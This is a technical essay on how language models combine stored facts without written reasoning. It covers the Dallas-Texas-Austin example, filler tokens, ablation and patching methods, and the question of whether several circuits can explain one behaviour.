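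Smaller models can fail on even simpler questions. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports a test with seven short sentences. Three give people's birth years, three say that another person was born in the same year as one of the first three, and the last asks for one of these other people's birth years. Guessing among the three years is right a third of the time, and no model with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, reliably did better. Other wordings and several changes to the architecture did not help.

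Size alone can't explain this, because Llama 3 8B Instruct is just as big. *Lessons* gave that model the facts about Russ and Hay in the prompt, along with ten other chains, and the model answered some of the two-hop questions correctly. Meta trained it on far more text and then fine-tuned it to follow instructions. Models seem to acquire latent composition late, and may learn a great many facts before they can combine any of them.

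### What newer models can do

Most of these results come from open-weight models or models from 2024. In January 2026, Ryan Greenblatt tested stronger commercial models on questions about real facts. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) reports that, without written reasoning, Google's Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 18% of Greenblatt's three-hop questions, and 34% when the numbers from 1 to 300 were inserted before the answer.

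The numbers are irrelevant to the question, so researchers call them filler tokens. They give the model more positions to work at, which may let it retrieve more facts in parallel or retry a lookup at several positions. They can't lengthen the longest possible sequence of lookups, because the number of layers stays the same and attention can only carry information from earlier layers to later ones.

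Brauer and colleagues found that filler also helped two open models. One of their tasks asks for the last letter of the name of a state's capital, which requires the model to find the capital and then spell it. Filler after the question raised accuracy from 61% to 70% in DeepSeek V3 and from 69% to 75% in Kimi K2, but filler before the question had no effect. Names end in some letters much more often than in others, so guessing probably accounts for part of the scores with and without filler, but it is less likely to account for the gain.

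Another of their tasks guards against memorisation by having the model add a random two-digit number to a numerical fact, such as 93 to the age at which Mozart died. Hardly any text would connect Mozart with the result. DeepSeek V3 answered 54% of these questions correctly without filler and 72% with it. The task requires less recall than the Dallas question because the second step is arithmetic, but the model still can't get the right total without using the age in some form.

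OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did much better than its predecessors in tests from September 2026. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* includes a task that chains up to ten lookups. Without written reasoning, Astra scored 100% on this task and GPT-5.5 scored 63%. The test suite lists the task under abstract reasoning, so it probably measures how well models chain steps more than how well they recall facts.

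Subramani compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 questions, many of them newly made up. At least one was a cipher to decode, but others do depend on stored facts. He told the models to give the answer immediately, and OpenAI's interface reported no hidden reasoning on any of the 540 attempts by each model. Astra did at least as well as Sol on every question. In one set of four, the model had to find a national capital, then the inventor after whom its airport is named, count the letters in the inventor's surname, and name the chemical element with that atomic number. The questions differed in how directly they identified the capital:

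| How the question identified the capital | Astra | Sol | Attempts per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| By name (Belgrade) | 100% | 30% | 20 |
| As the capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% | 50 |
| The same, with the river identified through the city of Ulm | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| The same, with Ulm identified as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% | 20 |

All four questions have the same element as their answer. Even if Astra had simply associated the airport or its inventor with that element, it would still have had to work out the capital in the last three. And if it had directly associated Einstein with the element, the longest question should not have been the hardest. This is what we would expect from a model that goes through most of the steps and sometimes makes a mistake along the way.

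It doesn't show that Astra goes through all of them. The difference between 70% and 62% could easily be chance with 50 attempts, so adding the step from Ulm to the Danube may not have lowered accuracy. Most surnames have between four and nine letters, which leaves about six possible elements, so a random guess would be right about 17% of the time. Astra's 20% on the longest question may therefore be no better than guessing. Repeated attempts at one question measure how consistently a model answers it, not how many such questions it could answer.

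Subramani acknowledges that the study wasn't systematic and that Astra may have skipped steps on some questions, though he thinks this unlikely for most. He puts Astra's limit at roughly four or five hops when some facts are fairly rare, compared with two or three for Sol.

He suspects that the improvement comes from looping, which would give the model a second pass through its early layers after it has found the bridge entity, much as back-patching does artificially. Astra reportedly works this way, although Raschka, who writes about machine learning, still describes accounts of its architecture as rumours. According to Subramani, OpenAI attributes the improvement to a more intelligent model, not to recurrence. Accuracy can't show which explanation is right, and neither can comparing Astra with Sol, because the two models probably differ in many other ways.

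### When both routes are available

Accuracy on questions without shortcuts measures how well a model can combine facts, but not how often it does so when a shortcut is available. Suppose a model correctly answers 60 of 100 questions that have no shortcut, and all of another 100 whose answers it has memorised. It may well have found the bridge entity on about 60 of the second hundred too. But it would also score 100 if it had used only the shortcut on every question, or if both routes had supported the same answer on most questions.

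Removing questions one at a time doesn't fully solve the problem, because a shortcut can matter without being strong enough to produce the answer alone. In an invented example, a wrong answer has a logit of 2, while the bridge route and the shortcut each add 1.5 to the right one:

| Active routes | Right answer | Wrong answer | Model's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge route only | 1.5 | 2 | Wrong |
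| Shortcut only | 1.5 | 2 | Wrong |
| Both | 3 | 2 | Right |

Shortening a question to test for a shortcut, as Biran and colleagues did with "The spouse of Imagine is", would miss a shortcut that works only on the full question. The model would get the shortened question wrong, so the researcher would keep the full one and count a correct answer as latent composition, even though the model would have failed without the shortcut. A text-based filter would lead to the same mistake if it missed a few documents in which the two entities appear together.

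An invented first entity protects better against shortcuts, because the model can't have associated it with the answer before fine-tuning. The 20% from the experiment with Nadia and Scala is therefore stronger evidence of composition than the 80% from SOCRATES, despite being much lower. But the model had few alternatives to composition in that experiment, so the result doesn't measure how much the answer "Austin" depends on the intermediate step through Texas when the training data also mentions Dallas and Austin together thousands of times.

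## What decoding and intervention can show about the route a model used

A correct answer leaves the route open, so researchers look for the bridge entity inside the model and interfere with it. They can decode it from a vector, ablate the components that carry it, swap it for another entity, or edit the first fact in the model's weights. On the Dallas question, each result supports only a limited conclusion:

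| Test | Positive result | Negative result |
|---|---|---|
| Decode "Texas" | The vector contains information about Texas | The tool found no trace of Texas at that place |
| Ablate the Texas components | "Austin" loses support, so these components supplied some of it | They supplied nothing, or something else made up for the loss |
| Swap Texas for California | "Sacramento" wins, so later layers can use the bridge entity | They don't use it, the swap missed it, or a shortcut outweighed it |
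| Edit the fact that Dallas is in Texas | The answer follows the edit, so it depends partly on that fact | A shortcut preserved the old answer, or the edit didn't carry over to the two-hop question |

No positive result in this table rules out a shortcut, and no negative result rules out composition.

### Decoding the bridge entity

*Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (2025) compared models that appeared to compose facts with models that appeared to memorise two-hop answers. The two groups differed in how they generalised and in how many questions they could learn. The researchers then trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to recover entities from vectors. The bridge entity was no easier to recover in the models that appeared to compose facts than in the others. It was also barely easier to recover than an arbitrary other fact about the first entity.

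Subject enrichment could explain why Texas can be decoded from the vector at "Dallas". If a model adds many facts about Dallas to that vector, Texas will be among them whether or not the model goes on to use it. A fair test would therefore also decode a fact about Dallas that the question doesn't need. If that fact can be decoded as well as Texas can, decoding Texas is poor evidence of composition.

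Some of the control prompts that Yang and colleagues used keep the song and change only the relation, so they provide stronger evidence that the model resolved a description such as "the singer of 'Superstition'". But they don't show that the model used the result.

*Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) added an intervention for this reason. After training a probe for each hop, the researchers inserted vectors from a second question whose entities differed from the original's at only one hop, so they could attribute any effect on the answer to that entity. Such pairs are easy to build from invented facts but rare among real ones. For example, no other state has Austin as its capital.

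### When two routes support the same answer

Ablation has a different weakness, which a made-up example can show. Suppose that composition through Texas adds 3 points to the margin of "Austin" over its closest rival, that a shortcut from Dallas adds 2, and that the rival leads by 1 without them. The margin is then

3 + 2 − 1 = 4.

Removing composition leaves a margin of 1, and removing the shortcut leaves a margin of 2, so the model answers "Austin" in both cases. The margin falls to −1, and the rival answer wins, only when both routes are removed. A researcher who removed one route at a time and looked only at the answer would conclude that neither route mattered.

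*Representation in large language models* (2025) describes this as causal overdetermination, in which each of several causes would have been enough to produce the outcome. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, uses the example of Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. The bottle would have broken if only one of them had thrown, but it would be odd to say that neither rock broke it.

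The change in the margin is more informative than whether the answer changes. The margin falls by 3 without composition, by 2 without the shortcut and by 5 without both, which gives each route's exact contribution. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend measuring logit differences for this reason. If researchers count only changed answers, they can attribute the whole effect to a component that happened to push the model over the threshold, and none of it to others that contributed just as much.

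But the margin recovers the contributions only if the routes add up. The routes could combine in other ways that give the same margin when both are present, and the same margin when both are absent:

| How the routes combine | Both present | Without composition | Without the shortcut | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They add up | 4 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| The shortcut makes up 70% of a loss | 4 | 3.1 | 2 | −1 |
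| Either is enough for full support | 4 | 4 | 4 | −1 |
| Both are needed for any support | 4 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

If the shortcut compensates, removing composition reduces support by only 0.9 points. Composition then seems less than half as important as the shortcut, although it supplied more of the support. Researchers can detect this compensation by holding the shortcut at its value from the normal run while removing composition, which brings the drop back to 3 points. If both routes are needed, removing either one reduces support by 5 points, and adding the two drops would give a total of 10 points when the routes supplied only 5 together. This could happen if a later feature needed input from both routes to pass its activation threshold.

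The interaction measures the departure from a simple sum:

interaction = loss without both − loss without composition − loss without the shortcut.

This value is 0 in the first row, 2.1 in the second, 5 in the third and −5 in the last. Joint removal is the most important of the three tests because the value can't be calculated without it.

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied how connections in GPT-2 small combine when it completes a sentence with the right name. They ran one search that replaced normal values with values from an altered prompt and looked for damage, and another that restored normal values in a run on the altered prompt and looked for recovery. If two connections are both needed, damaging either one has a visible effect, but restoring only one does not. If either is enough, restoring one has a visible effect, but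 damaging only one does not. Connections whose effects add up appear in both searches.

As a check, Chen and colleagues removed one or two connections into the same component. Where the searches had suggested that both connections were needed, removing the second made little further difference. Where they had suggested that either was enough, removing one had little effect. Where they had suggested that the connections' effects added up, removing two did much more damage than removing one. The labels are approximate, because some additive connections end up in the wrong group if one search keeps many more connections than the other.

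In 2024, Mueller expected multiple causes in language models to usually be additive, and noted that nobody had yet shown simultaneous causes in a large language model to be fully redundant. Niwa and colleagues later found near-additive routes for information about the year, which fits this expectation. An additive model is therefore a reasonable starting point for the Dallas question, but its two routes carry different information and could interact more.

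Testing each link of a route separately doesn't solve the problem either. In an example Mueller borrows from philosophy, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but would also have survived without the boulder. In the same way, Dallas could activate Texas and Texas could support "Austin" without the whole chain making a difference to the answer.

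### Zero ablation and resampling

The result of an ablation also depends on what replaces the original value. A neuron's activation is the sum of its average over a set of prompts and its deviation from that average on the current prompt. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the deviation, as *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains for attention heads. Resampling replaces the activation with its value on another prompt. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) notes that mean ablation and resampling delete information that varies across the chosen prompts but preserve information that is constant across them.

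McGrath and colleagues think resampling is probably the most principled ablation method because every value it inserts occurs naturally. They also note that mean ablation tests the effect of one average value, whereas resampling averages the effects of many real ones. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) used zero ablation in its main experiments but repeated them with mean ablation to check whether the findings depended on the ablation method.

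The choice can reverse a conclusion. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (November 2026), Ömer Tekin Yavuz tested groups of 12 MLP neurons. Each group has 2¹² = 4,096 subsets, including the empty one, which is few enough to measure all of them.

The first study used Qwen3-0.6B and ten questions about capitals, each with two lettered options. Yavuz selected 12 neurons from two layers, mainly by how much zeroing them reduced the model's margin for the right letter over the wrong one. Zeroing the whole group cut this margin by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons from the same layers had no effect. Zeroing a subset of the group reduced the margin by almost exactly the sum of the reductions from zeroing each of its neurons alone. Zeroing the whole group also cut the margin by 24% on ten new questions.

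When Yavuz replaced the neurons' activations with values from other capital questions, the margin changed by 1% at most, although these results would usually be taken as good evidence that the neurons help the model recall capitals. The activations were nearly the same on every question, typically deviating from their average by 0.12, compared with a typical size of 2.53. Zeroing a neuron therefore changed its activation about 20 times as much as changing the question did.

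The answer therefore depended on a nearly constant signal, and there is no evidence that the signal carried information about a particular country or capital. The neurons might still respond to any question about a capital, or help the model choose between lettered options. Resampling preserved both kinds of information because every replacement value came from another capital question in the same format. Resampling from questions about currencies, or from questions without options, could distinguish these roles.

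The same problem affects tests of the bridge entity. If zeroing a group of neurons changes the answer to the Dallas question, the group may have represented Texas or something shared by all questions about state capitals. Replacing the group's activations with those from questions about other states would remove Texas and keep what the questions share. It would also push the model towards the capitals of those states, so it's best to average over many states.

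### Swapping the bridge entity or editing the first fact

Anthropic's experiment replacing the representation of Texas with that of California in Claude 3.5 Haiku showed that later layers respond to the identity of the state, but not how much the original answer depended on the representation of Texas.

In the example above, composition contributes 3 points and the shortcut 2. Suppose that nothing else favours either capital. The lead of "Austin" over "Sacramento" is 3 + 2 = 5 before the swap. Afterwards composition supports "Sacramento", so the lead is −3 + 2 = −1. The answer changes even though the shortcut had supplied 40% of the original support. But the two leads together are enough to recover both contributions:

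composition = (5 − (−1)) ÷ 2 = 3,

shortcut = (5 + (−1)) ÷ 2 = 2.

This assumes that the contributions add up and that the route through California is as strong as the one through Texas. The second figure also includes any other preference for "Austin", such as a general tendency to name better-known cities.

Editing the first fact similarly redirects composition but leaves a direct association between Dallas and Austin in place. If composition contributed 2 points and the shortcut 3, instead of the reverse, the model would still give the old answer after a perfect edit. In some of the many cases where edited versions of GPT-J kept their old answers, composition may therefore have worked, but the shortcut outweighed it.

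It is difficult to make a swap affect only one route. Replacing the whole vector at "Dallas" with the one for "Oakland" redirects both routes, since both start there. To redirect only composition, researchers have to find and replace the part of the vector that represents the state, but replacing the part they find can create an effect that the model doesn't normally produce. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains how this happens.

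Take a vector of two numbers. The first differs between prompts, but no later layer reads it. The second could change the output, but it is zero on both prompts. The vectors might be (1, 0) for Dallas and (3, 0) for Oakland. Replacing the whole vector then has no effect, because only the first number changes. But suppose that a researcher replaces only the component along the diagonal, the direction in which both numbers grow equally. The patched vector is

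(1, 0) + (1, 1) = (2, 1).

The second number is now 1, which it never is on either prompt, and the output changes. The swap has activated a pathway that was inactive in both runs, even though it appears to have found where the model represents the state. Makelov and colleagues found such directions in MLP layers, both on the name task and in factual recall. They also showed that edits like ROME's can work the same way, which would explain why an edit can succeed in a layer that doesn't store the fact.

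*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) notes that other researchers dispute the inactive-pathway interpretation. It avoids the dispute by comparing the effect of replacing part of a vector with the effect of replacing the whole vector. It proves that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. If replacing the whole vector moves the margin by 2 points and replacing one part moves it by 3, replacing the rest must move it back by 1. The larger effect isn't better evidence that the part represents the concept.

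Methods that train a direction to change the output as much as possible tend to find such parts. On movie reviews, a trained direction just before the output of Qwen2.5-0.5B moved the answer three times as far as replacing the whole input did. Across 14 models, Tanyel and Ayvaz removed most of the excess at this location by training the direction to match the effect of replacing the whole input instead. Reports of a bridge-entity swap should therefore include the effect of swapping the whole vector at the same place. Comparing the two effects can expose an inflated result, but the whole-vector swap can't replace the narrower one because it affects both routes if the vector feeds both.

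Another useful control is to insert the *same* entity from a different context. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) did this in a looped model on chains of ten facts. Inserting a different bridge entity redirected the hops that followed, while inserting the same entity from another question largely preserved the answer. Damage from a foreign vector can't explain this difference, since both insertions used one.

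*Bridge Routing Heads* (2026) combined several tests on the same attention heads in multilingual models. Using Patchscopes, it decoded the bridge entity from heads that specialised in one language. Replacing these heads' outputs with their averages made correct answers to two-hop questions less likely. Strengthening the heads on questions that the model had failed raised its accuracy, and strengthening them more raised it further. Together, these results are much better evidence that the heads support composition than any one alone, but they don't show whether a shortcut also contributed.

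### From Scar to Simba

The second study by Yavuz examined an example from Goodfire, an interpretability company. Qwen3-32B answered "Scar" when given a riddle about who killed the father of the Lion King. When Goodfire removed a group of 18 neurons, the model answered "Simba", the bridge entity. Yavuz asked how many neurons such a change requires and whether different neurons could produce it.

The study used three small models and only two-hop questions that they answered correctly with a lead of at least one point over the bridge entity. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations at the last position with those from the first-hop question, here "Who is the main character of The Lion King?". An answer counted as flipped if the first token of the bridge entity then scored higher than that of the right answer:

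| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Flipped by all 12 neurons | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Flipped by 12 random neurons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Model's output began with the bridge entity | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| Neurons in the smallest subset that flipped the answer | 1 to 6 | 1 to 8 | 1 to 7 |
| Flipped questions with disjoint subsets that each sufficed | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

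On the Lion King question, four neurons were enough to change the answer in Qwen, seven in Gemma and eight in Llama. For 17 of the 28 questions whose answers flipped, at least two subsets of the group with no neurons in common could each change the answer.

Each of these subsets is a separate way to break the answer, not a separate route to "Scar". If either of two routes could produce "Scar" alone, disrupting one would leave the answer in place. Simple addition of the neurons' effects is enough to explain the result. Suppose that replacing any one of the 12 neurons reduces the lead of "Scar" by half a point. If the lead is 2 points, replacing any five neurons can flip the answer, and a group of 12 contains two separate sets of five. If the lead is 4 points, a flip takes nine neurons, and any two sets of nine share at least six.

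The data fit this explanation fairly well. An additive model explained 84% to 90% of the variation between subsets, although a subset's effect tended to be about a fifth smaller than the sum of its neurons' separate effects. Disjoint subsets existed for 13 of the 15 flipped questions on which the right answer led by less than 4 points, but for only 4 of the 13 with a larger lead. The link with the model's confidence is exploratory, because Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing the results for Qwen, and the questions also differed in other ways.

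The change to "Simba" also doesn't prove that the model had found Simba while answering the two-hop question. The inserted activations came from a run in which "Simba" was the answer, so inserting them could have introduced it. Zero ablation can't introduce an entity from another run. When Yavuz zeroed a separately chosen group in Qwen3-1.7B, the output began with the bridge entity on 6 of 11 questions, including "Simba" for the Lion King. In those cases the bridge entity was evidently available elsewhere in the network, as Texas was when Arora and colleagues weakened a single neuron in Llama. This still doesn't show that the model used the bridge entity to reach its answer, because it could have had access to "Kenya" and taken "Africa" directly from "Nairobi".

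Resampling gave a different result from the first study. Patching the neurons with activations from an unrelated two-hop question typically removed 85% to 92% of the margin. The neurons therefore responded to the content of the question, but much of the effect came from disrupting the right answer, regardless of which entity was inserted. The groups were also specific to their questions, typically moving the margin by more than 150% of its original size on their own question, compared with 9% to 18% on others.

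All of these models had under 2 billion parameters, and none answered more than 11 suitable questions. The interventions covered only the last position, so they would miss a bridge entity that affected the answer at "The Lion King". The selection favoured neurons with strong individual effects and could have missed neurons that matter only in combination. Yavuz identified the disjoint subsets from the margins without generating answers. Four small subsets that did produce "Simba" in Qwen all shared the same two neurons.

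### Separating simultaneous routes from switching

Researchers could test whether a model uses both routes at once or switches between them by swapping the first entity and the bridge entity independently on the same prompt. They would first keep Dallas and change Texas to California. Then they would hold the representation of Texas fixed and change what later layers receive directly from Dallas. Path patching, which Heimersheim and Nanda describe, makes the second swap possible in principle because it changes what one component passes to another without changing what it passes to the rest.

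Suppose that the two routes together always give "Austin" a lead of 5 points over "Sacramento". One model gets 2.5 points from each route on every prompt. Another gets all 5 from composition on half of its prompts and all 5 from the shortcut on the others. The lead of "Austin" would be:

| Direct input | Bridge entity | Both routes at once | Composition only | Shortcut only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
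| Dallas | Texas | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Dallas | California | 0 | −5 | 5 |
| Oakland | Texas | 0 | 5 | −5 |
| Oakland | California | −5 | −5 | −5 |

In every row, the average of the last two columns equals the figure for both routes at once, so only results for individual prompts could distinguish the two models. Researchers would need several wordings of each question to separate real differences between prompts from noise. They could also test whether the contributions add up. If they do, the first and last rows should have the same sum as the middle two. Inserting Texas from a question about Houston should change almost nothing.

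Swaps leave both routes running, so they can't reveal a shortcut that activates only when composition fails. To check for one on a prompt where the swaps suggest composition alone, researchers would also have to remove the bridge entity, preferably by resampling from many other states. If "Austin" lost its support, the model would have relied on composition for that prompt. If most of the support returned through the direct connection from Dallas, the shortcut would have been a backup.

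## Whether one circuit can explain a behaviour that several circuits reproduce

Suppose researchers find a circuit that links Dallas to Texas and Texas to Austin, and it still produces "Austin" when they switch off the rest of the model. A second search then finds a different circuit that does just as well. The model may have two mechanisms for producing this answer, the searches may have selected different parts of a single mechanism, or one of the circuits may work only because everything else is off. Most of the evidence on this problem comes from small models and from tasks simpler than factual recall, such as copying a word or choosing between two names.

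### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

The standard tests come from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the right answer is "Mary". Their score F is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the other name, averaged over sentences, and the full model M scored 3.56. To score a circuit C, they replaced the output of every attention head outside it with that head's average output on similar sentences about three unrelated people, and left the MLP layers in place.

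Their circuit has 26 heads. Some detect that "John" appears twice, others use this to direct attention away from John, and heads called name movers copy the remaining name to the output. They evaluated it on three criteria, where K is a set of components that they remove and v is a single component:

- **Faithfulness:** the circuit performs about as well as the model, so |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- **Completeness:** the two still perform alike after the same damage, so |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| is small for every set K in the circuit.
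- **Minimality:** every component matters in some situation, so for each v there is a set K for which |F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)| is large.

A faithful circuit can omit an entire route. Suppose either composition through Texas or a shortcut is enough to give "Austin" a lead of 4 points, and with neither, it trails by 1. A circuit containing only composition scores 4, the same as the whole model, so it is perfectly faithful. The completeness test exposes the omission by removing composition from both the circuit and the model. The circuit then scores −1, but the model still scores 4 because it has the shortcut.

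If the routes add up instead, with 3 points from composition and 2 from the shortcut, the composition circuit scores only 2, so the faithfulness test already shows a gap. But researchers who count right answers instead of measuring the lead would miss it, because the model still answers "Austin" with a lead of 2.

The 26-head circuit kept 87% of GPT-2's lead. Its score also stayed close to the model's when Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads or a whole class of heads. But when they searched for the sets whose removal would make the two scores differ most, they found differences of up to 3.09 points, almost as large as the original lead. Other parts of the model can evidently produce much of the same behaviour. A simpler circuit without the backup heads came within 0.1 points of the model's score, closer than the 26-head circuit did, yet random removals were enough to show that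 it was incomplete. A better faithfulness score therefore doesn't always mean a better account of the model.

### Backup heads and self-repair

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads when they removed all three name movers at once. The name movers had the largest direct effect on the right name, but its lead over "John", the wrong name, fell by only 5% because other heads took over the copying. The researchers added the eight most influential of these other heads to the circuit as backup name movers. In the intact model, four of the eight behaved much like name movers, while two tended to copy "John".

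They suspected that dropout was responsible. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, which could make the network more robust to damage. However, McGrath and colleagues found self-repair, which they called the "Hydra effect", in models trained without dropout. They also found that late MLP layers lower the score of the most likely token. If these layers lower the score less when an ablation has already reduced it, they would offset part of the ablation's effect even without a backup pathway.

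Backup heads contribute little until other heads are ablated, so an account of how GPT-2 normally picks "Mary" could reasonably leave them out. But the completeness test requires them, because it compares the circuit with the model after heads have been ablated in both. Whether a circuit should include backup heads depends on whether researchers want to explain an ordinary run or predict the effect of an ablation.

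### Every explanation of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked every possible circuit in networks with only a few neurons, which nobody can do in a language model. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They ran each candidate circuit as a separate network and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly.

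The researchers then tried to interpret each neuron as a logic gate. XOR can be described as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", and the two descriptions have different intermediate steps. The 85 circuits had an average of 536 interpretations each that were consistent with their activations, or more than 45,000 in total. The researchers also started with an algorithm and looked for places where the network might implement it. With two candidate algorithms, they found 159 mappings that passed every intervention test, including some for each algorithm.

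As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one interpretation, and preferring the simplest circuit didn't single one out.

These counts probably exaggerate the problem for language models. XOR has only four combinations of inputs, so a circuit has few tests to pass, whereas a circuit for capitals can be tested on hundreds of places. In line with this, Méloux and colleagues found fewer explanations when they trained a network on several logic gates at once, although the decline levelled off after four. But language models are also vastly larger, which increases the number of possible explanations. The experiment proves that more than one circuit can pass the usual tests perfectly, but we can't use it to estimate how many alternatives to expect in GPT-2 or Llama.

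### Seventy-five circuits for copying

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested whether different circuits in language models do different things. They used five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to continue a repeated sequence of unrelated words, so the correct continuation of "A B C D … A B C" was "D". The rule was always the same, but the researchers varied how common the words were in the training text. They used four frequency bands and a control condition with words of mixed frequency. For each model, they ran three circuit searches in each of these five conditions, which produced 75 circuits in total.

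The search method, ACDC, goes through the connections between components one at a time. It replaces what a connection carries with the value from a prompt without the repetition, and discards the connection if the output barely changes. The overlap between two circuits is

overlap = connections in both circuits ÷ connections in at least one.

On average, circuits for different frequency bands overlapped by 76% in the smallest model but only 37% in the largest. This drop is weak evidence that the larger model processes rare and common words differently, because circuits for the same band, found in separate searches with new words, overlapped only 1 to 3 percentage points more. In the largest model, just 21% to 27% of a band's connections appeared in all three searches, even though each circuit worked about as well on the other searches' test prompts as on its own.

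The researchers then tested whether the differences between bands had any function. Connections that ACDC had selected for only one band improved performance on the other bands 81% to 97% as much as on that band. They also moved the vector at the last position from a prompt in one band to a prompt in another. In models above 70 million parameters, the output became the word from the first prompt at least 94% of the time, about as often as when both prompts came from the same band.

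Most of the performance came from a shared core, but how much depends heavily on how the core is defined. In models above 70 million parameters, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of circuit performance. Connections found in all five recovered only 14% of circuit accuracy in the largest model and 71% in the smallest. If two connections can do the same job, one search may keep the first and another the second, and requiring connections to appear in every condition would then exclude both.

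A looser evaluation would have hidden this problem. Many studies keep all of a component's outgoing connections if it has at least one connection in the circuit, even the outgoing connections that the search rejected. This raised the accuracy of the strict core by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and by 85 points in the largest, from about 12% to 97%. The same practice could make the routes on the Dallas prompt harder to separate. If an attention head passes information about Texas to one component and supports "Austin" directly through another connection, an evaluation that keeps all of the head's connections would attribute part of the shortcut's effect to the composition circuit.

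Bayat Makou and colleagues found the same general pattern when the models had to choose between "is" and "are" to agree with a subject. They distinguish three possible reasons for finding several circuits: the search is unstable, several selections of connections are equally good, or the model contains several independent pathways. Their results directly support the first two and are compatible with the third, but showing the third would require removing several circuits in a targeted way.

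### Networks that copy or recall

A test that finds no difference in function is informative only if it could have detected one. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. After one cue, the network had to find an earlier occurrence of a word in the prompt and copy the word that followed it. After the other cue, it had to ignore the rest of the prompt and give an answer from a memorised table. Two prompts that differed only in the cue could have different right answers.

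Seven networks learned both rules. In six of them, removing the attention heads in the upper three layers damaged copying but not recall, while removing the MLPs in those layers damaged recall but not copying. The researchers ran this test before they searched for circuits, so they had independent evidence of two mechanisms.

The circuits then differed in both structure and function. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 79% on average, compared with 21% for different rules. A circuit for one rule scored 58% on the other, where choosing randomly between the two rules' answers would score 50%. Connections found only in one rule's circuit didn't help with the other rule at all.

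The control makes the result for word frequency much more convincing, because it shows that the same procedure can find separate mechanisms when they exist. It is less informative about the Dallas prompt. In the control, the cue determines which rule the network should follow, and the two rules give different answers. On the Dallas prompt, both routes start from the same words and support the same answer, so a circuit that used either route would transfer well to prompts that relied on the other. A transfer test could then suggest one mechanism when there were two.

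### Nearly separate circuits in GPT-2

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, deliberately looked for circuits with as little in common as possible. After finding one, they repeated the search with a penalty for every connection that the first had used. They required a circuit to work with all other connections set to zero, which is stricter than replacing them with values from another prompt. (They call a circuit that passes this test a sheaf.)

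Two circuits for the name task in GPT-2 have 1,158 and 1,289 connections. Both ranked the right name above the wrong one on every test sentence, but they shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of the connections found in either circuit. That is still about twice the overlap expected between random selections of the same sizes. Across 20 searches, the circuits averaged 929 connections and 99.6% accuracy, and only 11 connections appeared in every circuit.

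Chen and colleagues argue that these circuits differ from backup heads because both circuits are active in ordinary runs. But their ablations make it doubtful that the two are interchangeable. When they removed the first circuit from GPT-2 and kept everything else, accuracy fell to 46%, about chance, even though more than nine tenths of the second circuit remained. If either circuit were enough within the full model, the second should have kept the answers correct. Either some of the 96 connections the circuits share are essential, or the second circuit works only when the researchers also switch off the parts of the model that would interfere with it.

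One of their smallest circuits suggests how a circuit can succeed without reproducing the model's usual method. It has only three connections, which run from the input to the first MLP layer, then to a late-layer attention head, then to the output. It picked the right name in 87% of sentences. Yet Wang and colleagues had found that the same head normally lowers the right name's score, because it lowers the score of whatever name it draws on.

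A likely explanation is that the circuit leaves the head without any input to determine which positions to attend to, so the head attends to all of them about equally. It would then lower "John" twice and "Mary" once, leaving "Mary" ahead. This gives the right answer because "John" appears more often, whereas the name movers in the full model copy "Mary" after other heads direct their attention to it.

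Part of the variety among circuits also comes from using a lenient measure. With another search method, the lowest overlap between two circuits for the name task was 6% when they only had to favour the right name, but 34% when they had to match GPT-2's probabilities for the whole vocabulary.

### Why circuits with little overlap should exist

Chen and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that such circuits should be common. It treats the effect of a circuit as the sum of the effects of its connections, like the additive account of factual recall. Suppose that a model has E connections and we consider all circuits with s of them. The number of circuits is

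E! ÷ (s! (E − s)!).

Each circuit produces D numbers, one for every logit of interest on every test prompt. If no connection changes any of these numbers by more than B, each sum lies between −sB and sB. Rounding the sums to steps of size δ leaves at most about

(2sB ÷ δ + 1)ᴰ

different results. If there are more circuits than results, at least two circuits must have the same rounded result, so their outputs differ by at most δ everywhere. If there are enough circuits per result, two of them must also have little overlap. Small differences don't change the answer as long as the right token has a safe lead. If no logit moves by more than δ, a lead of more than 2δ survives.

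Testing more outputs can remove the guarantee that some circuits will match. Suppose a model has 20 connections, which gives 184,756 possible circuits of 10 connections each, and rounding leaves 101 possible values for each logit. Two logits have 101² = 10,201 possible results, so many circuits must give the same result as another circuit. Three logits have 1,030,301 possible results, more than the number of circuits, so a match is no longer guaranteed. Real models have far more connections, but a serious test also covers many more prompts.

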